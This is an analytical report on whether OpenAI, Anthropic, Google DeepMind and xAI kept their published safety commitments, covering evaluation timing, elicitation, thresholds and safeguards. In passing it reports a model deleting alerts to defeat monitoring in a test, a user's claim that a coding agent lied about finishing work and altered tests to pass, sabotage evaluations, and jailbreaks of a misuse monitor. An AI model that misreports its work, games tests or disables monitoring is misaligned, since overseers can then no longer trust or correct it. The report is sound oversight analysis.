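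In 2026 the argument over OpenAI's cards was about missing risk tiers rather than missing cards. But OpenAI was still changing the Astra card weeks after the release, so a proper check of whether it reported on time requires a copy of the card from the day of release.

Anthropic met a related commitment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, an analysis of whether a model might covertly undermine its developer or users, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, the same month it released the model. The promise set no deadline, but a report published that soon can hardly be called late.

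Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. The first interval began with the first report under version 3 of the policy. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, so the six-month limit could not have expired before 24 August. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* refers to an August report and an earlier one. If Anthropic published the August report by the 24th, it was on time; otherwise, it was at most a week late. The next report is due no later than the end of February 2027.

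### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, in a post announcing its Superalignment team, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI did not yet have a safety framework when it made this pledge.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", so later purchases don't increase the amount it promised. As the company's computing power grows, the pledge becomes a smaller share of the total and should get easier to keep. The period ends in July 2027, so a checker can't yet say that OpenAI missed the deadline.

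There are reasons to doubt that OpenAI is on track. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four years, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. This is evidence of a slow start, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will miss the target, because the company never promised to spend the compute evenly or through one particular team.

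The larger difficulty is measuring compliance. OpenAI has not published how much compute it had secured in July 2023 or how much it has since used for this work. It is also unclear what counts as "alignment", since training a model to follow instructions more reliably might be safety research or ordinary product work. Unless OpenAI publishes an account, outsiders will probably still be unable to verify the pledge in July 2027.

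### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap makes progress much easier to track because it gives each goal a target date and logs what happened (Anthropic, 2026). Missing one of these non-binding goals does not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy requires Anthropic to report whether it achieves them, and its Risk Reports must cover any it missed.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its first two goals, the data retention report and the launch of "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusually strong defences for its models. The table shows these and the other goals it had closed by 19 October.

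| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Early |
| Begin one to three moonshot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun "by April 2nd" | On time or a day late |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July, said its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal | On time or up to a week late |
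| First phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Inventory made and prototype environments built | Met the later date |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on live systems | On time |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October | Partly met |
| Internal red-teaming that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October | Almost three months early |

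This is a good record on timing, though nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Two entries are uncertain because wording such as "by April 2nd" gives only the latest possible completion date.

Anthropic gave the most detail about its red-teaming result. It built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for a total of 24 pairings. Anthropic reported that its system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

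The original goal referred to filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison mentions only biological weapons. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, as the goal allowed, and has promised a fuller write-up.

Anthropic postponed the first phase of its extreme-security project, which a checker who read only the final result would not notice. That phase was to list the components needed for a highly isolated research environment and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the work was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, saying the people involved could do more good on another security goal. Because it made the change before the deadline, it did not miss a deadline under the original wording.

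Anthropic promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't carry them out. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether it weakened a goal for that reason or because its priorities changed. In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, leaving aside the physical security controls it had included in its description of the project.

The constitution goal has the weakest outcome. Anthropic kept the public text current and reported alignment assessments for its models, but it red-teamed its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a promised check on samples of its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Dropping the check may be a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic didn't retire the goal until 19 October, 18 days after the target date, so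 the goal still counts as only partly met. Anthropic's next Risk Report should explain the shortfall.

As of 19 October, Anthropic had five dated goals still open:

- a policy proposal on embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026
- automated investigations of attacks that misuse its models, due on 1 January 2027
- central records of all critical AI development inside the company, with AI searching them for threats, also due on 1 January 2027
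- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027
- a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, due on 1 July 2027.

Anthropic can also meet its goal for a framework on pace by publishing an explanation of why it decided against making a proposal. In November, its chief executive published an essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. Anthropic could decide that this essay fulfils the goal, as it decided in July that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled an earlier one. A checker should then compare the essay with the goal's wording, which specifies options that address the risks of speed itself.

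## Checking whether evaluations were rushed or incomplete

A company can finish an evaluation on time and still learn little from it. To judge whether a test was informative, a checker needs answers to six questions about how the company ran it.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many days did the testers have? | Some dangerous abilities come to light only after long probing |
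| Which version of the model did they test? | Further training can add abilities after the test |
| Were the safeguards on or off? | Refusals can hide what a model knows |
| How hard did the testers try to bring out its abilities? | One attempt per problem can make a capable model look weak |
| What result had the company fixed in advance as too dangerous? | Otherwise it can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score |
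| Did testing end before the company decided to release? | A later result can't affect that decision |

Testers should turn safeguards off when they want to know what a model can do, and leave them on when they want to know whether the safeguards work.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o into one week. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date set by its leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

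A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

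Both sides agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The launch party is weaker evidence of rushed testing than it seems, because OpenAI could have held it whatever the tests showed. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team's warning to the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results is more worrying, because dry runs can speed up testing but don't help much with thinking about an unexpected result.

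The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product launches. Saunders resigned in February 2024, before GPT-4o's week of tests, so his remark is evidence only about the company's habits.

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after launching the model. According to the card, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) worked on various versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of that testing therefore took place after the public had GPT-4o. The later work may have concerned some multimedia features that OpenAI held back at launch, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI released something untested.

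The Post's account does not mention any test that OpenAI promised and then skipped. On this evidence, OpenAI probably fulfilled its duty to evaluate GPT-4o before release, but the quality of that evaluation is unverifiable.

### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, after allowing several months in the past. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

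Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* both repeat the same claim from the Financial Times, so a checker should count the three articles as one piece of evidence. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeats the Post's story about GPT-4o, so those two should also count as one.

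OpenAI replied that it had reduced the time its evaluations took by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

The point about automation is fair for some tests. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 problems, the model tries each one ten times, and each attempt takes six minutes. Run one after another, the attempts would take about 42 days. With 100 copies of the model working at once, they would take ten hours, and the results would be just as good. But if a test gives volunteers two weeks to plan a laboratory experiment with the model's help, extra computers won't shorten it. Open-ended probing by experts is also slow, as the two-month wait with GPT-4 suggests.

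So automation could explain much of the reduction, though it's unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the decline somewhat, since GPT-4's testers probably spent part of their six months inventing tests that later teams could reuse. The two newspaper reports concern models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence of how long OpenAI tests its models now.

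### Why haste alone is rarely a breach

Neither newspaper pointed to a rule that set a minimum testing time. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes when and how it will assess a model, but sets no minimum number of days for the assessment process. The intervals in Anthropic's policy governed how often the company tested, not how long each test lasted. A company under rules like these could do a required test in an afternoon and still comply.

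A few days after the Financial Times report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, proposed in *Clear-Eyed AI* that frontier models have a "minimum testing period." Compliance would be easy to check if companies published their testing dates. But a company could easily comply without testing more thoroughly, by running its usual tests in three days and letting the model sit for the rest of the period.

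A checker can learn more from a complaint about rushed testing by asking what the company left out because of the rush. The Financial Times reported two complaints that were more specific in this way, one about which version of the model OpenAI tested and one about elicitation.

### Testing a different version from the one released

OpenAI ran some of its safety tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

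Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a stronger accusation about o1, an earlier reasoning model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he concluded that the card's results did not come from the version OpenAI had released. He also thought the model's scores on many of the dangerous-capability tests were too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint.

Testing a checkpoint, a nearly finished version of the model, can be reasonable because it can give testers weeks to work. If they must wait for the final model, they may get it only days before launch. The checkpoint results will still be useful if the company sets its warning threshold low enough to allow for some later improvement in the model's capabilities.

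The allowance needed depends on the training that remains. The last tenth of a model's general training on text may change little, but the next stage, in which developers train the model to reason at length or use tools, can change a great deal. A company could run a short set of tests on both versions and publish the difference. Without such figures, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were basically identical.

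### The arithmetic of elicitation

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking problem each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

Suppose the developer has set its threshold at solving half of the problems in a set. If testers give the model one attempt at each problem, it solves about 10% of them and looks safe. If they give the same model ten attempts at each, it solves about 65% and crosses the threshold. This is why it mattered that some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 did not take the best of several attempts.

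The 65% figure assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model and that attempts are independent. Real sets of problems are more uneven. If the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, ten attempts leave its score at 10%. If it has a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, its score rises to about 45%. With independent attempts, an average of 10% can become anything from 10% to 65% after ten tries. Testers can't calculate the result from the single-attempt score, so they have to run the repeated attempts.

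How many attempts an evaluation should give a model depends on who might misuse it. A hacker can usually see right away whether a break-in has worked, and can easily try again. Someone following a laboratory procedure may not know which of ten answers is correct, and each failure could waste weeks and expensive materials. So ten attempts is a modest allowance for hacking, but it may overstate the danger in biology.

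Testers also need repeated tries to rule out an ability. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and they give it ten tries, there is a 35% chance that every try fails and they conclude that it can't do the task. They would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 299 if the model succeeds only 1% of the time. A computer can grade 299 attempts at a coding task overnight, but if an expert has to read each answer, a week of testing may well be too short.

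Fine-tuning is a more powerful form of elicitation. Testers give a model extra training on specialised material, such as data on viruses, to see how dangerous it could become. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models this way but had done so only to a limited extent, on an older, less capable model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gives a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o.

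OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. This did not answer the critics, who were asking why OpenAI had published no fine-tuned results for o1 and o3-mini, its stronger models. If the Financial Times described the commitment accurately, the verdict is "partly kept".

After OpenAI revised its framework that April, Adler wrote that it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. CyberScoop reported that he still wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off the commitment. The revision can't settle whether OpenAI followed the commitment for o1 and o3-mini, because it released both under the earlier text.

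### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing power before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had verified the results.

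Google's framework at the time required a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google had published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the previous November, but it released no new safety results with the Deep Think update.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had run new evaluations. As Gallagher recounts, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, calls this a correction and says Google also held that the jump in ability did not technically trigger the framework's requirements.

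Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, on 19 February, a week after the update (Constellation Research, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think breakthroughs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary high-thinking setting, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in the same setting. If the Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the upgraded model accounted for 46 points of the update's 53.5-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro, and the Deep Think mode accounted for only 7.5. That would make the original defence hard to accept, because Google had evaluated the old model and most of the improvement came from the new one.

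Several parts of the story are still inference.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize verified the result |
| The update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | An inference, but Google's announcement supports it strongly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro was "an entirely new model" | Gallagher's inference; Google says it built the model on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google ran extra safety evaluations before 12 February | Google's statement, without dates or results |
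| Google released the update without adequate tests | Nothing public settles this |

Google's framework required a risk assessment before the first external release of any new frontier model, but a later version needed one only if it brought a "material" increase in abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably a new version, so the dispute is over whether its increase was material.

An increase from 31.1% to 84.6% on a puzzle benchmark is material in any ordinary sense of the word. Google's framework named automated benchmarks, including tests of reasoning, as a way to decide whether a new risk assessment was necessary, and this result suggested that one was. Google's best defence is that the framework also allowed it to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". The benchmark doesn't test weapons knowledge, and a model can become much better at puzzles without becoming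 more dangerous. But Google would need some evidence that the old assessment still held.

The defence is weakest for cyberattack because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold there, which left Google little safety margin for a more capable successor.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro later described a full evaluation, which concentrated on Deep Think mode and found that the model had not reached any dangerous level. The model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor but remained below the critical level, and Deep Think mode did not make it more capable at those tasks. These may be the "additional" evaluations Google mentioned, in which case it may have finished them before 12 February, but the card doesn't give their dates.

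Google's claim that its framework required no new tests rests on a poor reading of the text and is a case of avoidance by reinterpretation. We can't verify whether it ran the tests in time anyway. If it finished them between 12 and 19 February, that would be a breach even though the model passed.

Two months later, Google DeepMind changed the clause. The 17 April version requires it to reassess a new model version only if performance has materially increased and the company believes the increase "could materially undermine" its reasons for accepting the risk. In the earlier text, that concern was the reason for the rule rather than a condition. Google's position in February would be much easier to defend under the April wording. The change log mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rightly welcomed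 the new version as a clearer account of when and how Google reassesses its models, but the new version also leaves more to Google's judgement.

### What a system card must disclose

In 2024 Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for. A reader can judge a test for dangerous capabilities only if the card includes answers to the six questions. A comparison with what people can do without the model also helps, because a raw score means little by itself. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card does fairly well on some of these points and badly on others.

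| What a reader needs | What the Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives |
|---|---|
| Dates and length of testing | Neither; only the month of publication |
| Version tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode; both with and without it for cyberattack |
| Safeguards on or off | Not stated for the dangerous-capability tests |
| Elicitation | "High levels of inference" for cyberattack; no number of attempts |
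| Results | Figures for AI research and manipulation; mostly descriptions for weapons and cyberattack |
| Result fixed in advance | Whether the model reached each threshold, but not where the thresholds lie |
| Comparison with people | A human baseline for AI research tasks and a non-AI baseline for manipulation |

Google refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail about its evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That report can explain Google's general approach, but Google published it three months earlier, so it can't include the dates of the Gemini 3.1 Pro tests or the number of attempts allowed.

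The missing thresholds make the results on AI research especially hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks scored against human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google reports that the average was still below its alert threshold. A reader can't tell whether that threshold was 1.3, in which case the next model will probably cross it, or 3, in which case the score was far below it.

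The tests of situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances, raise a similar difficulty. The model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on others were uneven. Google concluded that the model had not reached the alert threshold. That conclusion follows directly from the results if Google had decided beforehand that a model must do well on all of the challenges, but it is much less convincing if Google chose the rule after seeing the scores.

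The card also has a table showing small changes in ordinary content safety, such as a 0.10% change in how often the model's answers break Google's content policies. Those figures come from automated checks on everyday misuse and cannot replace tests of whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing a set of biology questions could help an attacker, and it could also spoil the test if the questions end up in the training data of later models. But the dates of a test, the version tested and the number of attempts would be of almost no use to someone building a weapon, so a company can't easily cite security as a reason for leaving them out.

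## Checking whether a crossed threshold brought the promised safeguards

An evaluation protects people only if the company acts on the result. To check that it did, an outsider has to trace five steps, from the test score to the day people start using the model.

| Step | What a checker looks for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score, and the score that counts as a warning | Weak testing hides the ability |
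| Decision | A statement that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or might have | The company explains away a worrying score |
| Required safeguard | The clause that applies at that threshold | The company reads the clause as not applying |
| Evidence | Tests showing that the safeguard works on this model | The safeguard is missing or weak, or testers tried it only on an older model |
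| Use | The date of release, or of internal use if the clause covers it | Use begins before the safeguard is ready |

The decision is usually the hardest step for outsiders to see. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The board can reverse leadership's decision.

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also know what burdens a "yes" will bring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

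### xAI's 50% limit

xAI's framework includes an unusually simple threshold. By Gallagher's account, xAI can't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask a neutral question to learn what the model treats as true, then put it in a situation that encourages a false answer.

A week after publishing this limit, xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, even though the model's score of 71.9% was nearly 22 points over the limit. The size of the gap made the first two steps hard to dispute, so xAI argued that the limit didn't cover coding models.

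This point has some scientific merit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes a similar caveat about a different set of tests, which measure harmful content in conversation. OpenAI doesn't think those tests reflect the real-world risk of a model meant for coding.

Honesty matters in coding too, because a coding agent runs commands and reports what it did, often to someone who hasn't read the code. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz quotes a user who complained that GPT-5.3-Codex would still "lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with agents like these than with chatbots.

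The limit as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models, so the release breached it. xAI could have added an exception a week earlier. Its best textual defence would be that its framework describes thresholds it "may utilize", which would make the limit optional. That reading would clear xAI of a breach but make the limit nearly worthless as a promise.

xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the model was dishonest 49% of the time. On that reading xAI kept to its limit.

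It did so by a margin that could easily be luck. If a test has 1,000 questions, the usual 95% margin of error for a score of 49% is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The model's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 52%. A more careful rule would require the top of that range to be below 50%. Grok Code Fast 1's score, however, was far too high for chance to explain.

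### GPT-5.3-Codex: the result and the decision

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had three tests for this threshold, each matched to a skill it had found in past attacks that caused severe harm.

- In professional capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
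- On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor.
- On OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

The model was the first to reach the warning level on all three tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets. It had no definitive evidence that the model qualified as High, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the rating.

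OpenAI had some evidence it could have used to argue that the model had not crossed the threshold. Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the scenarios in a harder benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of these documents, praised OpenAI for treating the doubt as a reason for caution.

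### The safeguards against misuse

A High rating for cybersecurity requires security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment. There is more public evidence about the misuse safeguards than about either of the other two.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of hacking, and tracked each account's risky behaviour. People who often used the model for sensitive security work had to verify their identity. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI also sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

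OpenAI also delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own software and run it at scale. As Goldman (2026) notes in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, the framework mentions trusted access as one possible safeguard. It doesn't require a company-wide delay to the API, so the delay appears to have been OpenAI's choice.

The safeguards had many weaknesses. OpenAI hired red teamers to attack the model that monitors conversations. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which got all six sample requests past the monitor. Others spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps in the monitor's coverage and found 132 cases where it failed to block something it should have.

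The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Given 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited ones. That sounds like near-total failure, but the number of attempts matters. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.778)^(1/200) ≈ 0.0075, or about 0.75%.

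An attacker would then fail well over a hundred times on average for each success, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice. OpenAI makes roughly the same argument, accepting that people will find more jailbreaks and relying on detecting them.

How well that works depends on the monitor. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the risky prompts (coincidentally the same as the Institute's figure) and 88.8% of the risky answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky, and OpenAI concedes that false alarms can delay detecting real attackers.

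The version problem from the last section also comes up here. The hired red teamers worked with earlier models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI thought a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly".

OpenAI met its commitment to put misuse safeguards in place and publish information about them. Whether they were good enough is a matter of judgement, because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, reasonably calls this standard "super vague".

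The security controls cannot be verified, because the card describes them only in a short, general passage. OpenAI probably copied that passage from an older card, since it refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. The controls may well have been in place, but the passage is poor evidence that they were.

### The disputed clause

The argument is about the remaining requirement. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".

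The Midas Project said OpenAI had rated the model High, which required these safeguards, but didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied, in a note in the system card, that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

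OpenAI came close to conceding that, if the duty applied, it had not met the standard. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for about five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous: it reviewed a model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

So the verdict depends on the framework's wording. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the same table row, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that an autonomous model could evade OpenAI's monitoring.

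OpenAI's reading has some support. The duty appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant to address a risk in the column beside it. The only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy, and it seems odd to require protection against a risk the model can't create.

Three features of the text count against OpenAI, and together they are stronger.

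The clause states a condition, large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. If OpenAI had wanted another condition, this clause was the obvious place to add it.

OpenAI's reading, that the cyber clause applies only to autonomous models, also makes the clause largely redundant. A separate table in the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category.

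The most telling evidence is in Appendix C.2, which the clause cites. The appendix lists claims a company could establish to meet the misalignment standard. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is evaluations showing that it can't act autonomously in the way the threat requires. The framework therefore treated a lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the duty, while OpenAI treats it as a reason the duty never arose.

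The difference may seem technical, but it decides who has to prove what.

| What is known about the model's autonomy | If lack of autonomy satisfies the duty | If autonomy triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that it has it | Other safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Tests show that it lacks it | Duty met | No duty |
| Nobody can measure it well | Other safeguards required | No duty, unless the company treats doubt as a trigger |

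The two readings lead to the same practical result except when nobody can measure autonomy well. OpenAI was in exactly that position.

Several commentators rejected OpenAI's account. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed, and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the company's explanations unconvincing. All three are active in debates about AI safety, and none is neutral. But the commentary on the 2025 text, written before the dispute, gave the same interpretation of the clause, qualified with "probably".

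"Probably" seems right. Most of the textual evidence suggests that the duty applied, but the risk column gives OpenAI enough of an argument that the wording doesn't plainly rule out its reading. Under the scheme used here, this is avoidance by reinterpretation.

OpenAI could also have argued that its internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define. That would have been hard to defend, because OpenAI's developers had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, and the company's monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools.

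OpenAI also had time to correct the framework's wording before the launch. In *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a system card from November 2025, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that coming Codex updates would do so, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. If OpenAI had revised the framework first, critics could have judged the revision on its merits. A note in a system card doesn't amend the framework, and OpenAI promised to clarify the point only in "future versions".

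OpenAI had still not replaced the text in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face and experts again questioned whether the company had the required misalignment safeguards (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, 2026).

### When the company can't measure the condition

If OpenAI is right that the duty applies only to autonomous models, the company needs a reason to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous.

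OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. It told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

The best independent support comes from Irregular, which tested the ability in question almost directly and found that the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" of an attack.

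Other evidence suggests the opposite. The model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, the proxy OpenAI named, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to Mowshowitz. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI itself describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" when discussing the Cyber Range results.

In one of those tests, the model set off enough alarms in a simulated network to fail its task. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. This shows some skill at disabling monitoring, which is the danger described in the risk column. It isn't evidence of misalignment, because the testers had asked the model to evade the defences.

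Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessor, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66. These were short tasks in which testers told the model to sabotage something, and the results didn't show whether it could hide what it had done. Apollo still warned that the gains might weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", which is the kind of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

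This evidence shows that OpenAI couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, not that the model had it. In the same system card, OpenAI was just as uncertain about the model's hacking ability and treated it as High. Mowshowitz argues that the same rule should apply to autonomy, so a company that can't rule the ability out should act as though the model has it.

One objection to this rule is that nobody has good tests for many possible dangers, and a company that assumed the worst about all of them could never release anything. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group use "holistic judgment", so OpenAI didn't have to wait for a perfect test.

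That objection is weaker when the company itself named the ability as a condition. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research priority in April 2025 and promised to work on measuring it. Ten months later it still lacked a good test, which benefited the company. If doubt always counts as "no", a company can avoid the safeguard by not building the test.

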